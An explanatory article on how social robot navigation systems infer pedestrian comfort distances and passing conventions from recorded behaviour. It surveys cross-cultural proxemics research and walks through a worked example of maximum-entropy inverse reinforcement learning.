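# Learning comfort norms from observed behaviour, and whether they hold for other populations

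## What does it mean to learn a comfort norm by watching people?

People walking near each other follow rules that they rarely state, such as leaving a certain gap when passing a stranger, keeping to one side of a corridor, and giving way at doors. Social robot navigation, the design of robots that move among people safely and acceptably, depends on these rules. Many engineers now try to learn them by recording pedestrians and using a program to infer what the pedestrians wanted. Most of this work concerns interpersonal distance, the physical distance between two people in an encounter. It draws on proxemics, the study of how people use space, which the anthropologist Edward Hall made widely known in the 1960s.

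Delivery robots already carry food through cities in Europe, the United States and South Korea. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) note in *Walking with Robots* that people who study these robots in the street keep seeing bystanders clear a path or change course for them. Suppose a company trains its robot on recordings of pedestrians in one city, where people keep right and leave about a metre when they pass, then uses it in another, where people keep left and pass at half a metre. (The cities and figures are invented.) A woman walking towards the robot steps to her left. The robot moves to its right, which is the same side, so the two are face to face again. Further on, the pavement is crowded, and the robot waits for a metre of clearance that nobody in this city leaves. Both problems arise because the robot is doing roughly what it learned from the recordings, not because the software has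 a bug in the usual sense.

### Why engineers record people instead of writing the rules down

A robot on a pavement has no equivalent of the lane markings, traffic lights and right-of-way laws that guide drivers. In *ACME*, a dataset of robot and pedestrian movement from eight sites in five countries, Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody has settled how close is too close, which side of a corridor to take, or how to yield in a tight space. The answers vary with culture and situation, and people seldom write them down. Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023) similarly observe in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* that the norms that could guide a robot are "often not verbalized".

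Engineers can still write some rules by hand. *Look Further* (2026) describes a planner by Kirby and colleagues that penalises paths more heavily on one side of each person than the other, so that the robot tends to pass on the side that is normal in the local culture. One such rule is manageable, but several can conflict. Keeping a metre away from one person may mean crossing to the wrong side of the corridor or cutting between two friends. The engineer then has to decide how much weight to give each rule, and the right weights change with the crowd. Marpally and colleagues give the example of a robot with a fixed minimum distance, which may do well on a quiet path but freeze on a busy one. *Learning social navigation from demonstrations with conditional neural processes* calls it unrealistic to hand-craft such techniques for every type of environment, society and crowd density.

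A robot could also learn by trial and error, but practising in the real world is expensive, and practising in simulation requires simulated pedestrians who react as real ones do. Nguyen, Nazeri and colleagues (2023) observe in *Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation* that a good model of those reactions is what roboticists were trying to build in the first place. Human walking is plentiful, and the team recorded about 20 hours and 100 kilometres of it from 13 people wearing sensor helmets.

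In *Socially Adaptive Path Planning in Human Environments Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Pineau (2016) argue that socially acceptable movement is very hard to define by hand but that people know it by instinct, so inferring it from them should be easier. This intuition underlies all this work and seems right, but the designer still has to choose whose instincts to record and in what circumstances.

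### Comfort, preference, norm and convention

Everyday speech lets these words run together. The robot's trouble in the second city is easier to diagnose if they stay apart.

Comfort is how a person feels about a given distance or movement. For robotics, Francis and colleagues define it more narrowly as the absence of annoyance and stress in people who interact with robots. Behaviour shows comfort only indirectly, and distance is an imperfect sign of it. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) had 32 volunteers walk towards a robot in a hallway 3.2 metres wide and rate each encounter from 1 (most dangerous) to 5 (most comfortable). The ratings correlated only moderately with how near the robot came, at 0.219 (0 means no relation and 1 the closest possible). The correlation with the robot's speed was about the same,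 at 0.214. The volunteers were young, most already knew mobile robots, and the robot moved at a brisk walk or twice that pace, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) also finds minimum distance insufficient as a measure of comfort. This matters because the "discomfort" scores that *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (2023) lists for judging robots rest largely on distances and on counts of intrusions into personal space, so a robot can score well without anyone having asked a pedestrian how the encounter felt.

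Preference is a person's ranking of outcomes, such as passing someone at 0.5 metres or at 1 metre. Comfort affects the ranking but does not determine it. A man who is late for a train may dislike squeezing past strangers and still prefer it to waiting behind them. For the same reason, the observed distance, which is measured from behaviour, can differ from the preferred distance, which a person would choose or report. Perhaps people in the second city pass at half a metre because the pavements are narrow, and nearly all of them would take a full metre if they could, but a recording of their positions would not show this.

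A norm is an expectation that members of a group share. It is descriptive if it concerns what people do and injunctive if it concerns what they ought to do. Everyone in the second city may expect strangers to pass at half a metre, and many may also think it rude to pass that close to an elderly person with a walking stick. Both expectations can persist for years because people often break injunctive norms. A camera above the street would record the close passes but not most of the disapproval.

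A convention is a norm that solves a coordination problem and could just as well have been different. The standard example is which side of the pavement to walk on. Francis and colleagues use the example of driving, where there is no reason to favour left or right without a norm, but following a local norm once it exists prevents conflicts. The woman who met the robot may not care which side she walks on, as long as the oncoming party makes the same choice. If a program watches her for a month and concludes that she likes the left, it will predict her movements at home very well but misunderstand the reason for them. If she moved to the first city, she could switch sides without losing anything, whereas getting used to a different distance might be harder for her.

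*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), a hallway experiment with robots, gives this some support. In the experiment, 69% of encounters ended on the same side, so there was clearly a convention about which side to take. Two of the robot's ways of moving did not signal a side early and left the choice to the person. Those encounters ended on the conventional side most often (81% and 76%), yet people rated these ways of moving lowest. They gave higher ratings when the robot showed its side early, even though the experimenters had picked that side at random. People seem to have valued knowing the side more than getting the usual one. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the side, because the ways of moving also differed in how much they signalled.

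### Who counts as a population

A population is the set of people from whom data come or to whom someone applies a model. Populations can differ by country, culture, age, situation or period. For a robot, the same commuters can be two different populations at eight in the morning and on a Sunday afternoon. Nguyen and colleagues recorded three walks on many routes, one casual, one neutral and one in a rush, because people in a hurry may walk at a different speed and keep a different distance from others.

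Transfer is the question of whether what a system learned from one population or setting stays accurate in another. *PopNavShift* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a small change can disrupt it. The study compared three ways of steering a robot around 202 simulated pedestrians, with and without a deadline for all of them, keeping everything else about them the same. The deadline reversed 8.6% of the comparisons when the three methods were ranked by the robot's travel time, and 22.4% when they were ranked by the average delay to pedestrians. An operator who tracks only the robot's travel time could therefore miss much of what has changed for pedestrians. The pedestrians' habits came from a language model that answered questions as invented personas, so the percentages are weak evidence about real streets. But the results do show that tests on different populations can favour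 different methods.

### What the program learns from a recording

A demonstration is a recorded stretch of behaviour from which a system learns. Sometimes a teacher provides it, as when Kim and Pineau had a person drive a robotic wheelchair around a university building and kept 17 logs of one to three minutes each. Often the people recorded were not trying to teach anything. In *Learning How Pedestrians Navigate*, Fahad, Chen and Guo take a large open dataset of pedestrian paths from an uncontrolled environment and treat the paths as "expert demonstrations".

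A reward function is a numerical score of situations or actions that a learner uses to represent what a person is trying to achieve. For a pedestrian, it might add points for getting nearer to the station, subtract some for coming close to a stranger, and subtract a few more for a sharp turn. (Many roboticists use a cost instead, with the signs reversed.) These amounts matter only relative to one another. Their ratios determine how long a detour the pedestrian would accept for another ten centimetres of room, which is the trade-off the engineer could not write down.

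Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a high total on such a score. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead uses observed behaviour to find a score that would explain it. The engineer first lists the features that might matter, such as crowding, the direction in which people are moving and the distance to the goal. The program tries a weight for each feature, works out how someone with those weights would probably move, compares the result with the recordings, and adjusts the weights until they make the recorded movements likely. The robot then plans its own routes with those weights. *SoGuDiff* (2026) describes weighted cost terms as a long-established way to encode social norms in navigation, with weights that engineers may set by hand or recover by IRL.

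Kim and Pineau's program inferred weights for steering a wheelchair from a few short drives. The weights sensibly gave a crowded patch of floor a smaller penalty, if the people on it were moving away, than a nearly empty patch that somebody was about to enter. The program also gave the speed of the surrounding crowd zero weight. Kim and Pineau found this surprising and suggested that speed may have carried no useful information because people in a crowd walk at very similar speeds. If they are right, the zero weight reflects the recordings, and the driver may still have cared about speed.

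IRL infers a score from people's movements because a program can apply a score to corridors it has never seen, while a copied movement may not suit a different situation. If the score captures what people want, it should transfer to new places better than a record of their movements would. Copying also works, and Nguyen and colleagues trained a policy to go directly from sensor readings to motion. Kim and Pineau tested how well a score transfers by collecting demonstrations mostly in an open laboratory, and none in a hallway, and then running the wheelchair in other conditions. Its paths were closer to a human driver's than a standard planner's paths were.

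### Three steps that can each fail

The inferred score may not capture what people want. Using the recordings to decide how the robot should behave in the second city takes three separate steps: from behaviour to preference, from one population to another, and from what people do to what a system should do.

To infer people's preferences from their behaviour, the program needs an assumption about how preferences lead to movements. Kim and Pineau assume that the demonstrator is unconsciously minimising a cost function. Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues (2016), in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that pedestrians cooperate so that everyone arrives as comfortably as possible, though they acknowledge that this assumption fails in an evacuation. If the assumption is false, the score can be wrong too. For example, the program may infer that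 people enjoy standing close together when they are doing so only because the platform is full, and more hours of observing the same platform will not correct the error.

A program that has learned the first city's comfort norms perfectly can still get them wrong for another population. Kim and Pineau expect their cost function to work in new environments "with similar pedestrian patterns", and the delivery robot's second city doesn't meet that condition. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026), a review, warns that findings from one region, type of robot or site may not carry over to another. Most of the recordings also show people moving among other people, and a pedestrian may want more or less room from a robot than from a person.

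How people behave can differ from how a system should behave. Kim and Pineau rule out this difference by definition, because they count a path as socially adaptive if it resembles the one a human would take. Kretzschmar and colleagues accept that in some applications a robot should not simply replicate human strategies, and they let an operator teach it different behaviour by remote control. Nguyen and colleagues report a frequent debate over whether robots should move through public spaces as humans do. Copying people could also reproduce bias. *From Learning to Relearning* (2021), which is about reducing bias in robot navigation, notes that IRL models for social settings aim to clone the way humans navigate. If the people in the recordings gave some groups less room than others, a faithful clone would do so too.

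The delivery robot made two mistakes. Its choice of side was a failure of transfer, and since the side is only a convention, an afternoon of local recordings would probably fix it. The distance is harder to correct. The same recordings would teach the robot to pass at half a metre, which would get it through the crowd, but they would not show whether people there like being passed that closely, or whether a heavy machine should come as close to them as a neighbour does. The following sections first explain how researchers measure a comfortable distance, then take the three steps in order.

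## How is comfortable distance measured, and how much does it differ between populations?

The delivery robot's engineers could have looked up a comfortable distance before recording anyone. The best-known figures come from Hall's *The Hidden Dimension* (1966), which divides the space around a person into four zones. The intimate zone, from touch to 46 cm, is for partners and close family. Friends talk in the personal zone, from 46 to 122 cm. The social zone starts at 122 cm and suits more formal dealings. The public zone is beyond that, and people there raise their voices and make little eye contact. In *Preferred Interpersonal Distances*, Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues (2017) summarise Hall's explanation, which is that people regulate intimacy by controlling how much they see, hear, smell and feel of each other. Within 46 cm, the other person's warmth and smell are strong and their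 face is blurred. Past 122 cm, people can only see and hear each other.

These limits are less exact than they look. Hall worked in inches and feet, so 46 cm and 122 cm are conversions of 18 inches and four feet. Later papers disagree on where the social zone ends. Sorokowska and colleagues put it at 210 cm, but *National Preferred Interpersonal Distance Curbs the Spread of COVID-19* (Gokmen, Turen and colleagues, 2020) gives 12 feet (about 366 cm). Hall split the social zone into a near and a far phase at seven feet (213 cm), so the lower figure probably covers only the near phase.

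Hall based his limits on middle-class Americans, mostly from the north-east, and thought that a distance that is intimate in one culture could be personal or social in another. He divided cultures, largely by geography, into "contact" cultures, where people stand closer and touch more, and "noncontact" cultures, where they stand farther apart and touch less. The contact cultures included southern Europe, Latin America and the Arab countries, and the noncontact cultures were North America, northern Europe and Asia. The evidence was thin, and Sorokowska and colleagues note that Hall's supporters frequently had only anecdotes.

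Some software nevertheless treats Hall's zones as constants. Favaretto, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Cultural Aspects in the Fundamental Diagram using Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe a simulation of walkers from different countries. A group member can stray between 1.2 and 3.6 metres from the others, depending on the group's cohesion, and both limits come from Hall. The simulation varies personality by country but uses the same American distances throughout.

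### Three ways to measure a comfortable distance

The least intrusive method is to observe people who do not know that anyone is measuring. A researcher films a street or a waiting room, or estimates distances by eye. This gives the observed distance under real conditions, and pedestrian datasets such as *ACME* do the same on a large scale. The drawback is that this distance depends on both people and on how crowded the place is.

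In a stop-distance test, someone walks slowly towards the participant, who says "stop" when coming any closer would be uncomfortable. The researcher then measures the gap. Only the participant decides and there is plenty of room, so the result is closer to a preference. But participants know they are being tested, and an experimenter approaching in a laboratory is not much like a stranger in a corridor. PsyPost's *People with a history of child maltreatment prefer larger social distances* describes an on-screen version that researchers used with 2,986 adults from 43 countries. A figure representing a friend or a stranger approached across a virtual room, and participants pressed a button when it was close enough. However, the figure had no body heat or smell, which are cues Hall used to explain the nearest zones.

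The easiest method to run uses a drawing. The participant sees two human figures with a scale between them and marks how near the other person may come. It takes a minute, needs hardly any translation and works on paper, so it is practical for comparing dozens of countries. But it relies on participants being able to imagine an encounter and judge what distance a few centimetres on paper represent.

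These methods measure slightly different things. The stop-distance test and the drawing give the *closest* distance a person finds comfortable, whereas observation gives the distance people usually keep, which may be larger. If an engineer took an average of 80 cm from a questionnaire and made it a robot's normal clearance, the robot would be at the edge of comfort for a typical respondent and too close for roughly half of them. Questionnaires of this kind also tend to concern conversations. People passing on a pavement are near each other for only a second or two and may tolerate less room, or want more if they are walking fast.

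Answers can also change because people perceive distance differently. *Perception of interpersonal distance and social distancing before and during COVID-19 pandemic* (Givon-Benjio, Sokolover and colleagues, 2024) found that after the outbreak people perceived others as farther away than they really were. Someone whose perception shifts like this might place the mark differently even if they feel the same about closeness.

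### Early tests of the contact and noncontact division

Watson and Graves (1966) compared small groups of Arab and American students in the United States and found that the Arabs sat closer together and touched more. Gokmen and colleagues report that Little (1968) found a narrower personal space among Greeks and Italians than among Swedes, Scots and Americans. Watson (1970) sorted foreign students in the United States into two groups much like Hall's and found that those from contact cultures had the smaller personal space.

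Many of the early comparisons used foreign students in the United States, who are young and educated and may already have adapted to American habits. If so, these studies could understate the difference between the countries. A study could also overstate the difference if it treats a small group of friends from one city as representative of the whole Arab world.

Later results were mixed. Shuter (1976) observed pairs of people in Costa Rica, Panama and Colombia and found that contact norms varied among countries that Hall's division puts in one class. According to Gokmen and colleagues, Remland and colleagues (1995) found that English, French and Dutch people prefer more space than Italians and Greeks do, which fits Hall's division. But Sorokowska and colleagues list that study both as confirming Hall's division and as not fully supporting it. They also call the placement of Asia problematic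 because studies disagree about it, and note that nobody had examined distance preferences in African countries.

They also count Evans, Lepore and Allen (2000) among the confirmations, although that study was about crowding at home rather than distance in conversation. It compared four ethnic groups in the United States. Asian Americans and Latin Americans perceived their homes as less crowded than Anglo-Americans and African Americans did, but high-density housing was associated with similar psychological distress in all four groups. People who seem at ease with closeness may therefore report less discomfort, or put up with more, and still suffer as much distress from it.

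### The survey of 42 countries

Sorokowska and colleagues wanted to replace this mix of measures with a single one. In 2013 they recruited 8,943 people aged 17 to 88 at 53 sites in 42 countries, through advertisements, through personal contacts and in shopping malls. They sought members of the general public instead of students. Each person filled in a paper questionnaire showing two figures, A and B, at either end of a scale from 0 to 220 cm. Participants imagined being A and marked how close B could come before they would feel uncomfortable in a conversation. They did this for a stranger, an acquaintance and a close person, which the team matched to Hall's social, personal and intimate distances.

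The paper gives overall average comfortable distances of 135.1 cm for strangers, 91.7 cm for acquaintances and 31.9 cm for close persons. These are almost certainly not averages of the answers, because after rounding they are identical to the intercepts of the paper's three statistical models. An intercept is what a model predicts when all its predictors equal zero, which here seems to mean a person aged zero in a country with a development index of zero.

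The country results do not fit these averages either. Jarrett (2017), in *You're in my space! How preferred interpersonal distance varies across the world*, puts the smallest national average for close persons at about 40 cm, in Norway. If no country is below 40 cm, the overall average cannot be 31.9 cm. Creighton, Capistrano and colleagues (2021), whose team included two of the original authors, reused the data for 22 European countries in *Physical Spacing and Social Interaction Before the Global Pandemic*. They found that most of those countries averaged less than 100 cm in every kind of encounter, including those with strangers. Britain was near the middle of the world ranking, at about 1 metre for strangers. An engineer who wants a single number for strangers would therefore do better with 1 metre than with 1.35 metres.

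The differences between countries are large at the extremes. MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (2017) lists the countries most comfortable with a nearby stranger as Argentina, Peru, Bulgaria, Ukraine and Austria, in that order. People in Romania wanted the most room, followed by those in Hungary, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Uganda. The averages run from just under 80 cm in Argentina to about 140 cm in Romania. These figures are approximate because the article shows them in a chart, which people have read differently. The Independent's *How personal space boundaries vary in different countries* gives 130 cm for Romania, and Gokmen and colleagues measured the chart in pixels.

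Hall's division into contact and non-contact regions fits this ranking badly. Argentina and Peru rank where he would expect, but Saudi Arabia, which is in one of his contact regions, has the third-largest distance of all 42 countries. Geography in general is a poor predictor of distance. Bulgaria and Romania share a border, as do Austria and Hungary, but the countries in each pair are near opposite ends of the ranking.

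How countries rank also depends on how well people know each other. Romanians wanted the most room from strangers but were among those who wanted the least from people close to them, at about 50 cm according to Jarrett. Norwegians were in the middle for strangers and wanted the least room of all from close persons. The correlation between the distances for strangers and acquaintances was 0.69, but between strangers and close persons it was only 0.38. If a robot learns from recordings that aren't labelled with who knows whom, and many of the people recorded in one city are couples and friends, it may learn a distance that would be quite wrong for strangers.

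### What might explain the differences?

Sorokowska and colleagues tested six characteristics of countries: average temperature, population growth, human development, favouritism towards one's own group, and two measures of parasitic disease. Only temperature predicted preferred distance. For each extra degree, people preferred to stand 0.82 cm closer to strangers and 1.27 cm farther from close persons. Between two countries whose average temperatures differ by 20 degrees, that comes to about 16 cm closer to strangers and 25 cm farther from close persons. Temperature had no detectable effect on the distance from acquaintances.

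The team offers three explanations, all of them guesses made after the fact. Physical warmth may encourage feelings of social warmth, and people in cold countries may stay close to their families partly to keep warm. Infections, which are more common in hot places, may also make close contact riskier, although the measures of parasitic disease had no direct effect.

The result for strangers also calls for caution, because six characteristics and three distances make 18 tests, and about one would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone. The effect for close persons (p < 0.001) survives a correction for this, but the effect for strangers (p = 0.015) does not. Temperature cannot explain why neighbours with fairly similar climates, such as Austria and Hungary, differ so much.

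Age and gender also had small effects. Women preferred about 3.7 cm more distance from strangers than men did, and 2.7 cm more from acquaintances, whereas most earlier studies had found that women prefer smaller distances. The questionnaire did not specify the approaching person's gender, so men and women may have imagined different encounters. People 50 years older preferred about 4 cm more distance from acquaintances and close persons, but age had no clear effect on the distance preferred from strangers.

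### How far to trust a national average

Some of the samples were small. Romania's extreme value comes from 56 people, 48 of them women. The average difference between the sexes is only 3.7 cm, so this imbalance would shift the Romanian figure by only about 1 cm. The sample size matters more, because if Romanians vary as much among themselves as Croatians do, the margin of error is about 8 cm in either direction. Romania would still be well above the middle of the table, but its lead over the next countries could be due to chance. This margin also assumes a random sample, and people a researcher meets in a shopping mall or through friends are not a random sample of a country.

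Variation within countries is a bigger limitation for anyone who wants to use these numbers. Hromatko, Grus and Kolđeraj (2021) report in *Do Islanders Have a More Reactive Behavioral Immune System?* that the survey's 614 Croatian participants wanted an average of 108.9 cm between themselves and a stranger, with a standard deviation of 28.7 cm. If the answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them fall between 80 and 138 cm. That is almost exactly the range between the averages for Argentina and Romania, the lowest and highest in the survey.

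If other countries have a similar spread, a randomly chosen Argentinian would want more room than a randomly chosen Romanian only about one time in 14, so nationality is quite informative for this pair. On the same assumption, a Briton would want more room than a Croatian about four times in ten, which is close to chance. Their national averages differ by about 9 cm. A robot that changed its distance setting for each country would gain something when moving from Argentina to Romania, but very little between most other pairs of countries.

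These findings describe what people say they would prefer. Sorokowska and colleagues acknowledge that real choices may differ, and that their wording could have influenced the answers because the phrase "close person" suggests a short distance. Everyone answered the three questions together, so one answer may have affected the next. There is no check of the drawings against the same people's behaviour.

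Some indirect evidence suggests that the answers reflect something real. Gokmen and colleagues compared the national averages with the growth of COVID-19 cases in 40 countries up to early April 2020, and found slower growth where people preferred larger distances. But their regressions included no other factors. Countries also differed in how much they tested and how soon they closed schools and shops, and any of these differences could produce the pattern, so I would not put much weight on this result.

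### What the pandemic changed

A national average can also go out of date. *COVID-19 and Social Distancing* (Croy, Heller and colleagues, 2024) compared two international surveys with nearly 14,000 cases between them. The first survey took place two years before the pandemic, and the second in May and June 2021, when infection rates had fallen. Preferred distances were 54% greater in the second survey. They increased in every country and every type of relationship, and the increase was larger among people who felt vulnerable to disease.

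Hromatko and colleagues used the 2013 drawing again in Croatia in April and May 2020, which gives an idea of the size of such a change. The table shows their results alongside some of the national averages from 2013, all in centimetres.

| Country and year | Stranger | Acquaintance | Close person | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, 2013 | 76 | 59 | 40 | The Independent |
| Britain, 2013 | about 100 | 80 | just over 50 | The Independent |
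| Croatia, 2013 | 109 | 90 | 76 | Hromatko and colleagues |
| Croatia, 2020 | 142 | 112 | 83 | Hromatko and colleagues |
| Romania, 2013 | about 140 | – | about 50 | Jarrett |

In the first months of the pandemic, Croatians wanted as much distance from strangers as Romanians had wanted in 2013. That was 33 cm more than an earlier Croatian sample had wanted. The two Croatian samples are not strictly comparable, because the later one was recruited through social networks, was about four-fifths women and included many islanders, who wanted more distance from strangers than mainlanders did. The difference between the sexes is far too small to explain the rise, but the recruitment method may have contributed.

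Croatians' preferences also became more varied. The standard deviation of the preferred distance from strangers nearly doubled, from 28.7 to 55.7 cm, so the average described a typical person less well. Some people probably wanted more than the scale's 220 cm maximum, in which case the true rise was larger.

Croy and colleagues unexpectedly found that people reported more touching during the pandemic than before it, even though the same population said it wanted more distance. Researchers would therefore have drawn opposite conclusions about whether people had become more reserved, depending on whether they had only the distance questionnaire or only a record of touching.

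How long the change lasted is less clear. Welsch, Wessels and colleagues (2021), in *Physical distancing and the perception of interpersonal distance in the COVID-19 crisis*, followed 136 people in Germany during 2020 and found that preferred distance varied with the number of infections, which suggests that much of the increase was temporary. However, the participants expected to keep somewhat more distance even after the risk had gone. People recorded on the same street in 2019 and 2021 may therefore differ in the distance they prefer, as two separate populations might.

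### Walking in single file

Questionnaires don't show whether people from different countries also move differently. To test this, researchers have had volunteers walk around a closed loop in a corridor too narrow for overtaking. They vary the number of people and record how fast everyone walks. The resulting relationship between crowding, speed and flow is called the fundamental diagram.

In this design, the length of the loop and the number of walkers fix the average gap, so it doesn't show how much room people prefer. With 15 people on a loop of 17.3 metres, the average is 1.15 metres in any country. People can still choose how fast to walk at a given gap. Someone who keeps up speed close behind another person is comfortable with less room, or at least less worried about a collision.

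The best-known comparison, by Chattaraj, Seyfried and Chakroborty (2009), is between India and Germany. According to Bilintoh and Zhang's summary in *Experimental examination of the alleged influence of cultural differences* (2022), crowding slowed the Indian walkers less than the German ones, and the Indians walked in a less orderly way. This would fit a greater tolerance for closeness in India.

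Favaretto and colleagues repeated the experiment in Brazil and compared their videos with German ones. The Brazilian and German distances became more alike as the loop filled up, and the team suggests that people in dense crowds act more as a mass and less according to their culture. Geometry alone may explain the result, because with 34 people on the loop the average gap is about half a metre and distances can't vary much.

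The paper is also inconsistent about which country's walkers keep more distance. One passage says Germans do, while another says Brazilians do, by about half a metre with 15 people on the loop. That difference is hard to reconcile with an average gap of 1.15 metres in both countries. The tracking software may have contributed to the inconsistency. The team trained it only on Brazilian footage, and its accuracy was about 98% on the Brazilian videos but only 91 to 93% on the German ones. When the software misses a walker, two gaps look like one large gap, so these errors would make Germans seem to keep more distance than they do. Favaretto and colleagues conclude that people's behaviour matches the preferences in the 42-country survey, but the results are too inconsistent to support this.

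Bilintoh and Zhang compared students and teachers at a school in Ghana with volunteers from an earlier Chinese experiment. Both groups walked around loops 25.7 metres long. With 20 people on the loop, the Chinese group walked at 0.65 to 0.69 metres per second and the Ghanaian group at 0.51 to 0.62. To estimate how much room people need, they fitted a straight line, *h* = *a* + *bv*, where *h* is the distance to the person in front, *v* is walking speed, *a* is the room a person needs when standing still, and *b* is the extra room needed for each additional metre per second.

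For China, *a* was 0.291 metres. For Ghana, one table in the paper gives 0.309 and another gives 0.358. Bilintoh and Zhang report a statistically significant difference between the countries, but this depends on using 0.358. With 0.309, the same test gives a score of about 1.3, well below the required 1.96. The slopes also differ between the tables. At 1 metre per second, Ghanaians keep 12 cm more distance than the Chinese according to one pair of values, and 3 cm less according to the other.

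Even a reliable difference between the groups would not show that culture caused it. Bilintoh and Zhang offer culture only as one possible reason. They could not analyse age separately, although the Ghanaian and Chinese groups had different mixes of ages and they noticed that older people walked more slowly. They also did not account for weather or motivation. They checked body size using published averages for the two countries, not measurements of the people on the loop.

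Each of these comparisons has roughly one group per country, so more precise tracking would not solve this problem. Any two groups of volunteers will differ somewhat, even if they come from the same town. To attribute a difference to culture, researchers would need several groups from each country, matched for age and body size and given the same instructions. Groups from different countries would then have to differ more than groups from the same country.

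## How does a system infer a preference for distance from the way people move?

People who walk freely choose how much room to leave, whereas people answering a questionnaire state the distance they want, and the single-file experiments fixed the average gap in advance. Someone who passes a stranger at 1 metre could have gone straighter and passed closer, or gone wider and walked farther. If many people face the same trade-off, the share who choose each option roughly indicates how much extra walking they will accept for extra room.

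IRL turns those shares into weights. Most of the systems in this section build on maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to model taxi drivers' routes.

### From a path to a score

The engineer divides the floor into small cells. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as which cell a walker is in and where everyone else is. An action is a step into a neighbouring cell, and a path is the series of states and actions from start to destination.

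Each state has a number for every feature on the engineer's list, such as closeness to other people, extra distance walked, or any departure from normal walking speed. Adding up a feature along the whole path gives its feature count, and the reward of the path is a weighted sum of these counts. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey use costs instead in a one-page abstract with the same title, and costs make the arithmetic below easier to follow:

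cost of a path = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …

Here each *f* is a feature count and each *w* is the weight on that feature.

To find the weights, the program needs a rule that links costs to behaviour. The rule in maximum-entropy IRL is that better paths are exponentially more likely:

probability of a path = exp(−cost) / *Z*

exp(*x*) means 2.718… raised to the power *x*, and *Z* is the sum of exp(−cost) over all the available paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two paths with the same cost are equally likely. A path whose cost is one point lower than another's is about 2.7 times as likely, and one whose cost is two points lower is about 7.4 times as likely. Walkers in the model therefore usually take a low-cost path, sometimes one with a moderate cost and very rarely one with a high cost.

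Allowing for bad paths is useful because people are inconsistent. If the program assumed that everyone always took the best path, a few odd detours could rule out every sensible set of weights. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this kind of model can treat such detours as random mistakes.

The exponential form comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Many patterns of behaviour would produce the same average closeness and average detour as the recordings. The principle is to choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one whose probabilities are most spread out, because any other would add preferences that the averages do not support. Ziebart and colleagues show that this leads to the exponential rule. The rule is a sensible way to reason from limited information, but it is not based on measurements of how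 people choose paths, and real pedestrians may not follow it.

Matching averages has another advantage, which Abbeel and Ng pointed out in 2004. If a person's true score is a weighted sum of these features, any behaviour with the same average features earns the same average score. A robot that matches the averages would then do as well as the person by the person's own standards, even if the program had found the wrong weights. This guarantee depends on the engineer having listed the right features.

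### How the program finds the weights

Starting from a guess, the program corrects each weight by comparing the model's walkers with the real ones:

new weight = old weight + step size × (expected count − observed count)

If the model's walkers come closer to other people than the real walkers did, the model's penalty for closeness is too low, so the program raises it. The program stops when the expected and observed counts agree. If each action has only one possible outcome, this procedure cannot get stuck at a second-best answer.

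Calculating the expected counts is harder, because even a small floor has too many possible paths to list. Ziebart and colleagues' program instead works backwards from the destination, adding up the attractiveness of all the routes onward from each place. These totals give the probability of each possible step. The program then works forwards from the start, using those probabilities to find how often the model's walkers would visit each place.

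The method was tested on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The program learned from a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403. Its predictions shared 78.8% of their distance with the real routes, a modest improvement on the 72.4% for a program that always chose the fastest route.

A driver who turns left ends up in the street on the left, but the result of a pedestrian's move can depend on whether an oncoming stranger steps aside. Gleave and Toyer show that under this kind of uncertainty, the original method is biased towards actions with unpredictable and possibly risky outcomes. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, removes the bias by measuring only the spread in the person's own choices, given what the person knows at the time. Many navigation systems avoid the problem by assuming that every step succeeds and replanning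 often.

### A worked example with three distances

Suppose someone is standing in a wide corridor, and a camera records which of only three possible paths strangers take past them. An engineer has chosen a closeness score that falls quickly with distance. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Passing distance | Closeness | Detour | Share of walkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 1 | 0 m | 20% |
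| 1.0 m | 0.4 | 0.1 m | 50% |
| 1.5 m | 0.1 | 0.4 m | 30% |

Everyone walks at the same speed, so speed cannot explain why they chose different paths, and the program can leave it out. That leaves two weights, *w*c on closeness and *w*d on detour.

With so few paths, there is no need for repeated corrections. Dividing one share by another cancels *Z*, and taking the natural logarithm removes the exponential, which leaves the difference in cost. Passing at 1.0 metre instead of 0.5 reduces closeness by 0.6 and adds 0.1 metres of walking. Passing at 1.5 metres instead of 1.0 reduces closeness by 0.3 and adds 0.3 metres. So:

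ln(50/20) = 0.916 = 0.6*w*c − 0.1*w*d

ln(30/50) = −0.511 = 0.3*w*c − 0.3*w*d

Dividing the second equation by 0.3 shows that *w*d is 1.70 greater than *w*c. Substituting this into the first equation gives 0.5*w*c = 1.087, so **the weight on closeness is about 2.17 and the weight on detour is about 3.88 per metre**.

The three paths then have costs of 2.17, 1.26 and 1.77 points. Their exponentials, exp(−cost), are 0.114, 0.285 and 0.171, which add up to 0.569. Dividing each by the total gives 20%, 50% and 30%, as in the recording.

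The correction procedure reaches the same answer more slowly. With both weights at zero, the model's walkers choose each path a third of the time, so their average closeness is 0.50 and their average detour is 0.167 metres. Real walkers average 0.43 and 0.17 metres. With a step size of 10, the first correction therefore raises the closeness weight to 0.70 and barely changes the detour weight, which becomes −0.03. Now 43% of the model's walkers take the widest path, and the average detour across all of them rises to 0.206 metres. This is too long, so the next correction raises the detour weight. After about a hundred corrections, the weights are close to 2.17 and 3.88.

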